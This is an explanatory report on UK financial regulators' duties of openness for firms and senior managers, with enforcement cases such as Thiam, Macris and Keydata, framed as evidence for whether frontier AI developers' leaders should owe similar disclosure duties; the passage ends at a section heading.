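# Personal duties of UK senior managers to be open with financial regulators, and whether AI developers' leaders should owe the same

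## How UK financial regulators hold firms and people to account

In the United Kingdom, banks, insurers and other authorised financial firms must cooperate with their regulators and tell them, unprompted, about anything they would reasonably expect to hear. Under rules in force at banks since March 2016, people who run or work in these firms also have a personal duty to be open with regulators, and the most senior of them must volunteer information too. Regulators can fine people who break this duty or ban them from the industry.

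The two duties overlap a good deal, since a company can only be open through its people. So what does a duty on a person add to the same duty on the company? The question also matters for the companies that train the most capable AI models, known as frontier developers. They hold information about their systems that governments want, and it is an open question whether their leaders should have a personal duty to disclose it. Finance is a good place to look for evidence, because regulators there have tried both kinds of duty side by side.

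### The two regulators and what they need to know

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how firms behave, including how they sell loans and mortgages and whether they are honest with their customers. In 2026 it counted around 35,500 firms whose conduct it regulates. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England, checks whether firms are sound enough to keep their promises, such as whether a bank holds enough money to cover sudden losses or an insurer could pay its claims. The Bank of England's *What is the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA)?* gives about 1,300 as the number of firms the PRA supervises; the FCA's figure is nearer 1,500. In 2013 the two regulators replaced the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which had done the work of both.

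Large banks answer to both the FCA and the PRA, and the industry calls them "dual-regulated". "Solo-regulated" firms, which include most asset managers and many small firms, answer only to the FCA.

Both regulators depend on firms to tell them about problems. Losses hidden in a bank's loans appear in its own records long before they appear anywhere else, and the first sign that a lender is misleading people may be an internal complaint that nobody outside the firm has read. The FCA's *Conduct of typical enforcement investigations* (2025) starts from the principle that the effectiveness of regulation depends to a significant extent on "an open and cooperative relationship" between the FCA and those it regulates. The PRA's rules require a firm to notify it of information which reasonably suggests that certain serious events have happened, may have happened or may happen in the foreseeable future,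 such as a problem with grave financial consequences for other firms. A supervisor would probably struggle to learn of a future problem except from someone inside the firm.

Regulators also get information from whistleblowers and foreign authorities. The FCA can compel a firm to hand over documents, compel people to answer questions, and require a report from an outside expert. But a power to demand answers is useful only if the regulator knows what to ask. The FCA watches 35,500 firms and concentrates on those it thinks riskiest, so a firm that looks healthy may get few questions. The duty to volunteer information has to fill that gap.

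### The duty on the company

Principle 11 in the FCA's *Principles for Businesses* (2025) requires a firm to deal with its regulators "in an open and cooperative way" and to disclose to the FCA "anything relating to the firm of which that regulator would reasonably expect notice". Fundamental Rule 7 in the PRA's *Fundamental Rules* imposes the same duty in almost the same words, except that the firm must disclose to the PRA.

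The duty to cooperate mostly covers how a firm responds to a regulator's requests, while the duty to disclose covers what it must tell the regulator without being asked. A firm must disclose anything the regulator would reasonably expect to be told, even if the firm thinks the matter is too small to mention.

The duty also covers a firm's activities anywhere in the world, and the firm must be open with foreign regulators that have authority over its business as well as UK ones. The duty to disclose extends to the activities of other companies in the same group, so the regulator may expect to hear about a problem at a sister company.

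The FCA can discipline a firm that breaks a Principle, but it has to show that the firm was at fault in some way. Customers cannot sue for damages just because a firm has broken a Principle. In practice, then, the FCA itself has to notice when a firm has failed in its duty to be open with it.

### The three parts of the Senior Managers Regime

The duties on individuals are part of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (the Senior Managers Regime for short). The FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime* traces the regime to the banking crisis of 2008 and to misconduct such as the manipulation of LIBOR, an interest-rate benchmark used in loans and other contracts around the world. Parliament set up a Commission on Banking Standards, which recommended a new system of accountability centred on senior management, more responsibility for firms to check that their own staff were fit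 for the work, and better standards of conduct at every level of a bank. Parliament legislated in December 2013, and the regime has three parts that follow those recommendations fairly closely.

The regulators specify a list of senior manager roles, including chief executive, chair, head of finance and head of risk, and a firm cannot appoint anyone to one of them until the FCA or the PRA has approved that person. When the PRA handles the application, it also needs the FCA's consent. Each senior manager ordinarily has a written statement of their responsibilities, so the regulator can look up who was responsible when something goes wrong. The regime attached names to responsibilities that mostly existed already, and did not require firms to reorganise or hire new people for these roles.

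Certified staff are the tier below them, and their jobs could cause significant harm to the firm or its customers. They do not need a regulator's approval, but the firm must check every year that each one is fit and proper and issue a certificate. In October 2026 the two regulators proposed abolishing this arrangement.

The third part, the conduct rules, applies most widely. It is a short list of standards that each person must meet, and the National Law Review (2026) describes the rules as binding almost all staff. The PRA's *Conduct Rules* are narrower, covering senior managers, certified staff and certain non-executive directors of banks and similar firms. Everyone whom the rules cover must be open with regulators, and the most senior people must also volunteer information.

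The regime has applied to banks, building societies, credit unions and the largest investment firms since March 2016. Insurers, which previously had a separate regime for their senior managers, came fully under it in December 2018. For solo-regulated firms, the National Law Review gives a date of 2021 for "most other authorised firms", but the FCA, the better authority on its own rules, gives December 2019. *Senior Managers and Certification Regime*, guidance from the CISI, a professional body for people in finance, gives 9 December 2019. A trade-press report from earlier that year, *FCA to extend Senior Managers and Certification Regime to solo-regulated firms* (Di Lorenzo, 2019), put the number of firms about to join at around 47,000. Administrators of financial benchmarks followed in December 2020.

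After that extension, a system that Parliament had designed with large banks in mind covered tens of thousands of firms, many of them tiny. Among solo-regulated firms, the FCA places the most requirements on those it classes as "Enhanced", which are generally the large ones.

### A case against an individual, step by step

A case begins when the regulator appoints investigators. The FCA normally tells the person under investigation, and may hold an early meeting to explain its concerns and roughly how long the investigation will take. Investigators then collect documents and interview witnesses. For reasons of fairness, transparency and efficiency, they use legal compulsion as standard practice, even with people who would have talked voluntarily.

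If someone refuses a compulsory interview, a court can treat that as contempt and impose a fine or prison sentence, and the FCA may also bring a case for breach of the duty to be open and cooperative. The FCA will not bring proceedings against someone only for refusing a voluntary interview, although it may draw an adverse inference from the refusal. Giving misleading answers can lead to separate action.

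Once investigators understand a case well enough to judge a suitable penalty, the FCA normally offers a settlement period, usually 28 days. Someone who agrees the facts, the breach and the penalty in that period gets 30% off any fine, but no reduction in a ban. The Bank of England, which includes the PRA, goes further in rewarding candour after the event. It allows up to 50% off in appropriate cases for early admissions, and since 2024 has run a scheme in which the subject of an investigation gives a full account, with the relevant documents, at the outset.

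If there is no settlement, the FCA's case goes to its Regulatory Decisions Committee, a panel whose members are separate from the staff who investigated. The rest of the route involves three notices and possibly a court:

1. The committee may issue a warning notice, which sets out the action the FCA proposes. The recipient can see the evidence, including material that might undermine the FCA's case, and usually has 14 days to respond in writing.
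2. If the committee still thinks action is right, it issues a decision notice, which records what the FCA has decided to do.
3. The recipient then has 28 days to take the case to the Upper Tribunal, an independent court that considers the matter afresh, normally in public. It can reach its own view of the facts, and it decides what action the FCA should take, which may be none.
4. A final notice sets out the terms of the action the FCA is taking. It comes after the Tribunal has ruled, or straight after the decision notice if nobody went to the Tribunal.

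The time limits here come from the FCA's *Enforcement Information Guide* (2017), and the FCA's *Decision Procedure and Penalties Manual* (2026) explains what each notice means. The PRA's cases also go through a warning notice and a decision notice, and a separate committee handles contested cases.

The FCA's *Enforcement*, an overview of its powers, says that it publishes decision notices when it decides to act, so a person's name and alleged misconduct can be public well before the Tribunal has heard any evidence. A final notice after a settlement records facts that the person agreed to, perhaps partly to get the discount, and that no court has tested. Only a case that someone contests to the end produces an independent finding about who knew what and what they should have told the regulator.

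### The sanctions

The mildest formal penalty for an individual is a public censure, a published statement of what the person did wrong. A fine is more serious, and the most serious penalty is usually a prohibition order, which bars someone from some or all roles in regulated financial firms. The FCA can also suspend a person from specific roles for up to two years. It can prosecute crimes such as insider dealing, but a breach of the conduct rules is a disciplinary matter.

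Regulators fine and ban people under different parts of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. The Bank of England (2024) lists separate sections for the PRA's powers to make prohibition orders and to discipline misconduct, each with its own warning notice and decision notice. One person can therefore receive both penalties for the same events, or persuade the Tribunal to remove only one of them.

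Firms face similar penalties to individuals. The FCA can censure or fine a firm, bar it from particular activities for up to 12 months, or withdraw the authorisation it needs to operate. It can act against the firm, individuals, or both.

### Why the person might matter

Regulators can sanction individuals as well as companies partly because shareholders largely pay a bank's fine, while the executive who decided to keep quiet may lose nothing or may have left by then. A prohibition order applies to the executive personally. It also gives the executive a reason to speak that is separate from the company's interests, which matters most when the company would be better off, at least for a while, if nobody said anything.

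This argument about incentives could fail in practice. A manager's pay and promotion depend on the firm, and may matter more to them than a remote chance of a fine years later. Managers under the duty might also take more legal advice and end up saying less. Where the regulator can already compel answers, the personal duty adds something only if it brings out information the regulator had not thought to ask for.

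How much the personal duty adds also depends on the kind of company. The National Law Review reports an FCA estimate that one individual performs every senior management role at around 18,800 firms. In such a firm, the personal duty and the company's duty fall on the same person, and any fines would often come out of much the same money, so the personal duty adds little. It adds more in organisations where bad news passes through several people before anyone decides whether to tell the regulator, such as large banks and the companies that develop frontier AI.

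## The earlier duty on approved persons and its first cases, 2001 to 2016

The personal duty of openness is older than the Senior Managers Regime. From 2001 until March 2016, the approved persons regime imposed it on anyone at a bank whom the regulator had approved for a role. The FSA, and later the FCA, punished several people in those years for staying silent or lying. Two of them held senior posts at very large companies, where a personal duty ought to make the most difference.

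### What Statement of Principle 4 required

Statement of Principle 4 was a single sentence. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2016) to the banker Achilles Macris sets out the wording in force in 2012, which required an approved person to be open and cooperative with regulators and to "disclose appropriately any information of which the [Authority] would reasonably expect notice". An accompanying code of practice described conduct that, in the regulator's opinion, did not comply with the principle. Principle 11 places nearly the same duty on firms.

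Approved persons were directors, senior management and customer-facing employees, according to Anderson's *UK Government Considers Radical Changes to Approved Persons Regime* (2013). Anyone else at a firm had no personal duty to the regulator under Statement 4, however much they knew. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards complained in *Changing banking for good* (2013) that this gap left many of the people involved in the LIBOR scandal out of reach.

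The current conduct rules split the old duty into Individual Conduct Rule 3, the duty to be open and cooperative, which binds almost everyone at a firm, and Senior Manager Conduct Rule 4, the duty to disclose, which binds only senior managers. The old wording applied both duties to every approved person, so an adviser who sold products to customers had the same duty to volunteer information as the chief executive. The 2016 change removed that duty from such advisers and extended the duty to be open to many staff who had never needed approval.

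The FSA could punish an approved person for a firm's silence in two ways under section 66 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. It could act against someone who broke a Statement of Principle, such as Statement 4, or someone who was "knowingly concerned" in a breach by the firm. In either case, its policy was to act only where the person was personally at fault, because they had acted deliberately or had fallen below a standard that was reasonable in the circumstances.

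### Tidjane Thiam and the bid for AIA

In early 2010 Prudential, one of the UK's largest insurers, tried to buy AIA, the Asian arm of the American insurer AIG, for $35.5 billion. Prudential had a market value of about £15.2 billion and planned to raise £14.5 billion from its shareholders, which would have been the UK's largest ever rights issue. Tidjane Thiam, Prudential's chief executive since September 2009, also chaired The Prudential Assurance Company, the regulated insurer within the group, where he was an approved person.

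The FSA's *Final Notice* (2013) to Thiam describes the events almost day by day. On 31 January Prudential's directors heard about the deal from Credit Suisse, the bank advising on it. They agreed that the main danger was a leak, and that the FSA was a possible source of one. The next day Credit Suisse advised Prudential to approach the FSA by 3 February, but Prudential thought the deal was still too uncertain. Over the following weeks the planned date for the approach moved to 17 February, then to the 15th, the 24th and the 26th, and finally to 1 March, the day Prudential expected to sign.

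On 11 February Thiam told his board that the US Treasury, which controlled 80% of AIG's shares, had become much more supportive of a sale. The FSA later concluded that it should have been told about the bid by that day at the latest. On 12 February Thiam and another director went to the FSA's annual meeting about the group's strategy. FSA staff asked detailed questions about growth in Asia and about plans to raise equity and debt. Thiam talked about Asia at length but did not mention AIA.

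By 17 February Prudential had told its largest shareholder about the deal. The FSA heard about it on the afternoon of 27 February, after the media had published a rumour that morning. It then had to assess a very complex transaction in a hurry and decide whether to suspend Prudential's shares, while foreign regulators were asking it for help. Prudential dropped the bid on 3 June, after AIG refused to accept a lower price.

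Thiam defended himself on several grounds. He had regarded the deal as "highly unlikely" until 28 February. The board had agreed when to approach the FSA, and he did not want to override it. The FSA already knew that Prudential was interested in AIA, because an earlier bid had leaked in 2009. None of his advisers had told him that the rules required disclosure. He also argued that a meeting already in the diary could not create a duty to disclose something he otherwise had no duty to disclose.

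The FSA rejected each of these arguments. It said uncertainty could excuse silence only at a very early stage, before there was anything definite enough to be worth reporting. Thiam had accepted in interview that it was for him to judge whether to speak at the meeting, and the board expected him to take the lead on timing. The FSA added that although others might also have been to blame, this did not clear him. It also thought he did not need advice, because documents from the time indicated that he knew the FSA should hear about the deal.

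His most interesting argument is about the meeting, because a duty to volunteer information should not depend on which questions a regulator asks. The FSA answered that the meeting was one of the facts by which to judge the duty. But by the FSA's own account, the duty had arisen the day before the meeting. The meeting mainly made the silence harder to defend, because a question about raising capital was very close to a question about the deal.

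The FSA published its final notice on 27 March 2013, publicly censuring Thiam but not fining him. According to The Independent, he was the first FTSE 100 chief executive the FSA had censured. The two Prudential companies that broke their own duties paid fines totalling £30 million.

The FSA gave no express reason in the notice for not fining Thiam, but it did list the factors it weighed. Some counted heavily against him. He was experienced, he had repeatedly been advised to contact the FSA, and he had said nothing when staff asked about closely related matters. In his favour, he had made no profit and had a clean record, and the FSA accepted that he and the insurer had thought about their obligations and got them wrong. It also compared the case with others against individuals at large firms whose fitness it had not questioned. It wanted to send "a clear message to directors" about openness,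 and it presumably thought that naming the head of a FTSE 100 company would do that.

The FSA did not allege that Thiam had acted recklessly or deliberately broken the rules. It said in its press release that it had not found him unfit to work in the industry, and it did not ban him from any role.

The FSA censured Thiam for being knowingly concerned in Prudential's breach of Principle 11, not for breaking Statement of Principle 4 himself. Thiam argued that he would have no case to answer if the case against Prudential failed, and the FSA based its findings about him on Prudential having broken its duty. The FSA could therefore act against a chief executive for his company's silence without using a personal duty of openness. A personal duty would have let it act without first proving that the company was at fault, but this made little difference in Prudential's case because the same silence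 broke both duties. Thiam took the case to the Tribunal and then withdrew, so no court tested these points.

### Achilles Macris and the "London Whale"

The FCA did use Statement of Principle 4 against Achilles Macris. From London, he ran the international side of JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which managed the bank's excess deposits. One of the portfolios he oversaw traded credit default swap indices, which are bundles of contracts that pay out when companies default on their debts. The press called Bruno Iksil, one of the traders, the "London Whale" because his positions were so large.

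The FSA had supervised this office unusually closely since October 2010. In November 2010 it wrote to the bank listing the matters it wanted to be told about, including significant changes in risk appetite and material changes to risk limits or strategy. Macris received a copy. The duty depends on what a regulator would "reasonably expect" to be told, which is usually open to argument, but here the FSA had put much of its expectation in writing.

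The FCA notice does not attribute the losses to Macris, who did not run the portfolio from day to day. In January 2012 he reprimanded the traders for "overtrading" and refused to approve their new strategy, which needed sign-off from someone more senior. In early February he said that the bank should keep winding the portfolio down gradually. Managers senior to him decided to go ahead with the strategy anyway, and the positions grew quickly. On 23 March those managers ordered trading to stop until they had discussed the portfolio, which had by then lost $234 million that year.

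Macris then spoke to the FSA twice. On 28 March, he was the bank's most senior representative at a routine supervision meeting. On 10 April, he joined a call of about 20 minutes that JPMorgan had requested after a *Wall Street Journal* article about the size of its positions. Staff had prepared speaking points to reassure people that the press reports were inaccurate.

| | What the FSA heard | What Macris knew |
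|---|---|---|
| 28 March | The portfolio had lost $200 million | It had lost about $290 million |
| 28 March | It had been hard to rebalance, but was now balanced and needed no more trading | It had been over an internal risk limit since 22 March, and senior managers had halted trading |
| 10 April | Nothing material had changed since the meeting | Losses were about $610 million, and he expected to lose at least $100 million more that day |
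| 10 April | A standard measure of its risk had fallen from $115 million to $58 million since 2009, partly because of a hedge | Most of the fall came from a change in the bank's model |

The day before the first meeting, Macris had told senior managers that he was putting the portfolio into "a kind of crisis mode". Two days after the meeting, he emailed to ask for urgent help and copied in those managers. Shortly before the call, he forwarded the latest loss figures to the traders and asked when they expected to stop losing money every day. He was sharing the bad news with managers and traders inside the bank, while the FSA, which was far less able to find it out for itself, got a calmer version.

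The FCA faulted Macris partly for statements on the call that he "allowed" the FSA to hear without correcting them. His duty therefore covered what colleagues said in front of him as well as his own words. The FCA thought that even a "high level and generalised indication" of concern, without every figure, would have been enough, because FSA staff could then have asked questions and formed their own view. It also acknowledged that the call was short, had a specific purpose and came on a difficult day. Macris never corrected the FSA's mistaken impression, and by the end of April the portfolio had lost over $2 billion. The Irish Times' *UK watchdog fines ex-JPMorgan banker over 'London Whale' trades* puts the eventual loss at $6.2 billion.

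The FCA found that Macris had been negligent, and on 9 February 2016 it fined him £792,900. It calculated the sum in five steps:

1. It took away any profit from the breach, and found none.
2. It took his income for the 12 months to 29 April 2012, which was £6,293,041. It rated the breach as level 3 for seriousness, which meant 20% of that income, or £1,258,608.
3. It reduced this by 10% because JPMorgan had clawed back some of his pay when it dismissed him and he had not contested it. That left £1,132,747.
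4. It considered adding more to deter others, and decided that the figure was high enough already.
5. It took off 30% because he settled.

The result was about an eighth of his income for that one year. The FCA did not ban him.

The settlement discount at that stage would normally have been 20%. The FCA explained the additional 10% by saying that in exceptional cases the nature or seriousness of its action may have changed substantially, so that the two sides could have settled earlier if the case had begun on a different basis. It therefore seems likely that the FCA began with a more serious allegation. Macris called the outcome a "major climbdown".

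The FCA had already given a harsher account in 2013, when JPMorgan settled with regulators. It said in its findings against the bank that the unit's management had "deliberately misled" the authorities (The Daily Telegraph, *‘London Whale’ scandal chief is fined £800,000*, 2016). Macris said that this identified him and that the FCA should have let him respond before it published. The Court of Appeal agreed with him in May 2015, and the FCA was still contesting that ruling when it fined him.

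The bank's settlement therefore describes as deliberate much the same conduct that Macris's own settlement describes as negligent. A company that wants to end a case has little reason to defend the reputation of a manager it has already dismissed, while the manager has a strong reason to bargain over individual words. The finding of negligence is the better guide to what Macris did because the FCA made it against him personally, but it was still negotiated.

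### Keydata and outright lies

Thiam and Macris left things out, and the regulators accepted that neither had set out to break the rules. The case against executives of Keydata, a company that sold structured investment products, was about deception. Ellis reports in *Upper Tribunal upholds £76m FCA Keydata boss fine* that the Tribunal found both Stewart Ford, the chief executive, and Mark Owen, the sales director, had lied to the FSA in compelled interviews. Ford hid his true involvement with Lifemark, a company behind some of Keydata's products, and Owen hid commissions he had received.

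The Tribunal also blamed both men for failing to tell Keydata's compliance officer, Peter Johnson, not to mislead the regulator. A firm normally talks to its supervisors through its compliance officers. Reichman reports in *Ex-Keydata compliance officer drops FCA ban appeal* that Johnson had misled the FSA several times. The FCA banned and censured him, and would have fined him £200,000 but for his serious financial hardship.

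The FCA issued its decision notices to Ford and Owen on 7 November 2014, and the Tribunal ruled on the appeal on 6 November 2018. It upheld fines of £76 million on Ford and £3,240,787 on Owen, and left in place their bans from any regulated role. The FCA then issued its *Final Notice* (2019) to Ford. Financial Institutions News' *FCA confirms Keydata individual fines* (2019) reports that the Tribunal did not accept all of the FCA's points, and that both men had broken Statement of Principle 1, on integrity, as well as Statement 4.

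Ford's fine was nearly a hundred times larger than Macris's, but not only because he lied to a regulator. He was also found to have lacked integrity, and the fine reflects his whole conduct at Keydata. Industry bans are a better comparison, since the regulators banned the men who lied but not the two who kept quiet.

All of these people were under a personal duty when they misled the FSA or failed to tell it something important. The duty did not stop them, but cases like these cannot show how often it worked, because a manager who spoke up in time would not have ended up in a notice. The cases do show how a regulator proves this kind of breach. The FSA and FCA could point to a particular meeting, call or interview, a named person who took part, and documents showing what that person knew at the time.

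### What the Parliamentary Commission complained about

Less than three months after the Thiam censure, the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards published its final report. The Commission, made up of members of both Houses and chaired by the Conservative MP Andrew Tyrie, concluded that top bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. It called this an "accountability firewall" and said that regulators had rarely got through it.

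The Commission blamed much of this on the approved persons regime, which it called "a complex and confused mess". The regime mainly screened people when they took a job. It did not define what each person was responsible for, so when a bank failed, the regulator struggled to prove that any individual was at fault. The Commission heard no case for new civil penalties. It thought the existing ones, including very large fines and permanent bans, were strong enough and the problem was that regulators had rarely used them.

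Its main proposals followed from that diagnosis:

- A Senior Persons Regime would assign every key responsibility in a bank to a named senior individual, who would keep it even after delegating the work or sharing the decision.
- A Licensing Regime would cover other staff who could seriously harm the bank or its customers, and bind them to a new set of Banking Standards Rules.
- After a successful case against a bank, the senior person responsible for the area would have to show that they had taken all reasonable steps to prevent the failing. The regulator would no longer have to prove that they had not.
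- A new criminal offence would cover reckless misconduct in the management of a bank, with prison as a possible sentence.

These proposals concern responsibility for decisions. The Commission's conclusions on individuals and on enforcement directly address candour towards regulators only twice. The Commission recommended that the new rules require staff to report conduct that fell below the standards, both to senior management and to regulators. It also recommended heavier penalties for firms that fail to cooperate, and leniency for firms that quickly report minor mistakes, so that fear of an overreaction would not "stifle the free flow of information".

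The Commission mostly thought that the bankers could plausibly claim ignorance because nobody had made it their job to know. The FCA (2013) read the complaint the same way in its response that October, summarising it as a lack of personal accountability. If the bankers were lying about what they knew, they were misleading investigators, which Statement of Principle 4 already covered. Making someone responsible for an area may still help with candour indirectly, since a person who has to know about a problem has less excuse for failing to report it.

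The openness cases also count against the idea of a firewall. Thiam had argued that his board decided collectively, which is the defence the Commission said regulators could not overcome, but the FSA dismissed it. It is easier to prove that someone kept quiet at a particular meeting than that they ran a division badly for three years. So the Commission's evidence supports assigning responsibilities to named people, but it is weak evidence that the old duty of openness had failed. The Commission thought the existing Statements of Principle were "not intrinsically wrong" and wanted the new rules to draw on them.

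The government replied on 8 July 2013, within three weeks. Jennings-Mares (2013), in *Changing Banking for Good or for Better?*, notes that the government agreed with the principal recommendations but thought that some needed more detailed work. Samuel, in *Full of sound and fury*, doubted that the will to reform was really there, but called its first response "almost over-enthusiastic". In October the government put forward amendments to a banking bill already before Parliament.

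The resulting Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013 replaced the approved persons regime at banks and similar firms. The Commission's Senior Persons became senior managers, and its licensed staff became certified staff. The Act also created a criminal offence. Parallel Parliament's *Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards Debate* (2016) records that a minister in the House of Lords cited criminal sanctions in September 2016 as part of the answer to the accountability firewall. The Act included the reversed burden of proof as well, but Parliament removed it in 2016 before any regulator had used it.

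The Act left the wording of the conduct rules to the regulators, which kept both halves of Statement of Principle 4 almost word for word but changed who had to follow each one.

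## The personal rules in force since March 2016

On 7 March 2016, two rules replaced Statement of Principle 4 at banks. Individual Conduct Rule 3 (Rule 3), in the FCA's *COCON 2.1 Individual conduct rules*, is "You must be open and cooperative with the FCA, the PRA and other regulators." Senior Manager Conduct Rule 4 requires senior people to "disclose appropriately any information of which the FCA or PRA would reasonably expect notice". The PRA's versions use the same words.

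COCON, the FCA's Code of Conduct sourcebook, contains six individual rules and four senior manager rules. Individual Rule 1, which requires people to act with integrity, and Individual Rule 2, which requires due skill, care and diligence, also matter when someone keeps quiet.

The FCA labels every paragraph of COCON as either a rule or guidance. The duties are rules, but almost everything that explains them is guidance, parts of which the FCA rewrote in April and September 2026. Guidance shows how the FCA interprets its rules, but it does not bind the Upper Tribunal, which had to interpret the rules itself in the case of Jes Staley, a former chief executive of Barclays.

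### Who has to follow each rule

Rule 3 binds nearly everyone who works at a firm in the regime. The FCA's *COCON 1.1 Application* exempts 20 kinds of job, including receptionists, cleaners, drivers and vending machine staff. The exemption covers only people who do nothing else at the firm. Some exempt staff see sensitive information, such as a chief executive's personal assistant, who may read every email about a problem but have no duty to the regulator.

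Under the FCA's *Non-Financial Misconduct (No 2) Instrument 2025* (2025), "employee" includes people who personally provide services to a firm under its supervision, direction or control, so some contractors must also follow the rules. Certified staff must comply even if their firm has never mentioned the rules.

The PRA's version of Rule 3 doesn't cover ordinary employees, so a bank trader without a certificate has the duty only under the FCA's rules. This makes little practical difference, because the FCA's rule also requires openness with the PRA.

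Senior Manager Conduct Rule 4, the disclosure rule, binds approved senior managers, employees who do a senior manager's job without the approval they need, and every board director of a UK firm. The FCA does not apply the other three senior manager rules, on control of the business, compliance and delegation, to non-executive directors who need no approval, so disclosure is the only senior manager duty that the whole board shares. Since April 2026, Rule 4 has also bound people who stand in for an absent senior manager, a change the FCA made in its *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026).

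Senior Manager Conduct Rule 4 does not apply to certified staff. The head of a large trading desk may know much more about a problem than any director, but the rule does not require them to volunteer it to the regulator.

Senior managers must follow the rules wherever in the world they are working, and so must certified staff whose jobs at UK firms involve taking material risks. The rules cover other employees only when they work from a UK office, or when they work for a UK firm and deal with a UK client from an office abroad.

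At a bank, the rules cover a person's work on any of the bank's activities, whether or not they need authorisation. At other firms, the rules mostly cover financial business, but they also cover anything likely to harm the firm's finances or the integrity of the UK financial system.

### What "open and cooperative" means

The FCA does not define either word. Instead, the FCA's *COCON 4 Specific guidance on conduct rules* gives examples of conduct that breaks Rule 3:

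- failing to pass on information promptly through the firm's internal procedures after a regulator has asked a question;
- holding back something the person knows when a regulator asks about it;
- missing an interview or refusing to answer questions;
- failing to send documents by the deadline.

Except for the first item, the FCA accepts that there can be a good reason. Its examples are legal privilege, the right to avoid self-incrimination, a court order, and another legal or regulatory obligation. As the guidance is worded, refusing either a request or a demand for an interview could be a breach, but the FCA's stated policy on voluntary interviews is more lenient.

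All of these examples begin with a regulator asking for something. When it compares the two duties, the FCA likewise says that Rule 3 "normally" relates to responses to requests, which suggests that the rule can sometimes apply without one. JPMorgan itself requested the April 2012 call on which Achilles Macris let the FSA hear a misleading account of the bank's losses. A manager who did that today would presumably break Rule 3, because someone who chooses to speak to a regulator and misleads it is not being open.

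He could also break Rule 1. The FCA's examples of conduct without integrity include misleading a regulator "by act or omission". They also include knowing that a regulator has misunderstood a material issue and failing, without reasonable cause, to correct it. Rule 1 applies to every employee covered by the conduct rules, so even a junior employee can sometimes break it by staying silent.

"Other regulators" must have recognised jurisdiction over the activity and the power to call for information from the firm or from certain people in it. They can include exchanges and overseas regulators, so a British banker who misleads the supervisor of the bank's New York branch can face discipline in London.

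Senior Manager Conduct Rule 4 names only the FCA and PRA, but the FCA's guidance defines additional regulators for that rule. It is unclear what this adds, because the test is still what the FCA or PRA would expect to be told. Perhaps the safest reading is that the UK regulators would usually also want to hear about a serious matter reported to a foreign regulator.

### When telling the firm is enough

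The FCA places the duty to contact a regulator only on people who are responsible within the firm for reporting to that regulator. Other employees can pass information up through the firm's procedures, but if the firm has none, an employee with information that the regulator has asked for must go to the regulator directly.

This arrangement makes sense for a large company, because a regulator would learn more from one considered report than from hundreds of employees separately describing the same half-understood problem. But it also lets the firm control what the regulator hears, and an employee's message can get lost or softened on the way up.

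The FCA treats anyone who takes steps to influence a decision not to report, or who acts with the intention of obstructing a report, as one of the people responsible for that decision. That person can then break Rule 3 by failing to report, even if reporting was never part of their job.

The part about influencing a decision does not mention bad intentions, so it could cover a manager or in-house lawyer who honestly argues that a matter is too small to report. They would share responsibility for the decision but would not necessarily have broken the rule, because the FCA must still show that they were at fault. Someone who had looked into the matter properly and reached a reasonable view should not be found at fault.

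The FCA's examples under Rule 3 do not clearly cover an employee who discovers a problem that no regulator has asked about. Rule 2 does, because one example of a breach is failing to give the firm material information that the person knew, or ought to have known, they should provide. The first step in bringing such a problem to a regulator's attention therefore rests on a duty of care to the employer.

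This arrangement is in some tension with the integrity rule. An employee who has reported a problem internally presumably has "reasonable cause" for not correcting the regulator's mistaken belief. That excuse looks weaker if the employee later learns that managers suppressed the report and the regulator still holds that belief. The FCA does not address that situation directly.

Since September 2026, the guidance has also listed retaliation as an example of a breach of Rule 1. Retaliation here means causing a colleague significant detriment because they complied with Rule 3 or Senior Manager Conduct Rule 4, or used the firm's whistleblowing procedures. Anyone who retaliates against a colleague can break the rule, though managers are most likely to do so.

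### What "disclose appropriately" means

A senior manager has to give regulators important information without being asked. The FCA says it treats senior people differently because they are likely to have access to more of this information and to have the expertise to recognise it.

They do not each have to report everything they know, though. The FCA describes a sequence of steps for a senior manager who comes across something the regulators could reasonably expect to hear about:

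1. The manager works out whether the information falls within their own responsibilities. For an approved senior manager, these are in the statement of responsibilities.
2. If it does, the manager makes sure that the appropriate regulator receives it, provided that disclosure is "otherwise appropriate".
3. If it does not, the manager may assume that the responsible colleague is dealing with it, unless there is a reason to think otherwise.
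4. A manager who is unsure whose job it is, or whether anyone has acted, must ask.

"Appropriately" therefore seems to cover who makes the disclosure and by what route, as well as what it contains. A report from the firm will usually be enough, so the manager need not write separately, but the manager may not ignore the matter. Senior managers who are themselves responsible for reporting to a regulator must also do so promptly.

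The FCA strengthened this part of the system in April 2026 through guidance on Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2, which requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their business complies with regulation. Examples of a breach now include failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the firm meets its own duty to notify the FCA, or that employees, agents and contractors who learn of something reportable pass it on. The FCA had proposed that staff should report "without delay". Some respondents objected that this was stricter than the other senior manager rules, and the final guidance refers instead to prompt disclosure.

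These additions fill a gap left by Senior Manager Conduct Rule 4, which concerns information that a manager has come across. If nobody in a division dares to pass bad news up, its manager has nothing to disclose. Under the new guidance, the manager can be at fault for the broken reporting line even without having known the facts.

### What a regulator would "reasonably expect"

The test depends on what the regulator would reasonably expect to be told, so a manager's own opinion that something is unimportant is not decisive. The FCA considers whether it would be reasonable for the manager to assume that the information would be of "material significance" to the regulator, and whether any decision not to report it followed reasonable enquiry and analysis.

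A manager who decides not to report something and turns out to be wrong has therefore not necessarily broken the rule. A written record of who considered the question, and on what facts, would be valuable evidence. A manager in doubt can also call the FCA to discuss it, an option the FCA mentions in its guidance on delegation.

The firm's own obligations help make the test less vague, because the FCA treats a firm's duty to report something as relevant to what its senior managers should do. Its example concerns the Consumer Duty, a set of requirements to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, under which firms must report other firms that may not be complying. A senior manager responsible for the matter should ensure that the firm makes the report, or make it themselves. Other senior managers should check that the report has been made if they cannot safely assume so.

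The information can also be personal. Private life is generally outside the conduct rules, but a senior manager must disclose private matters that are material to their fitness for the job. The FCA's examples include insolvency and prosecution for fraud or certain other offences. The FCA's *Specific guidance on senior manager conduct rules* (2019) listed whether the information concerned the manager or the firm as one factor in judging a failure to disclose. The FCA deleted that factor in September 2026 and now states explicitly that the rule covers both.

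Here a personal duty clearly goes further than a duty on the company, because a manager may be the only person at the firm who knows about their own prosecution, and the firm cannot report what it does not know.

### How much fault the regulator must prove

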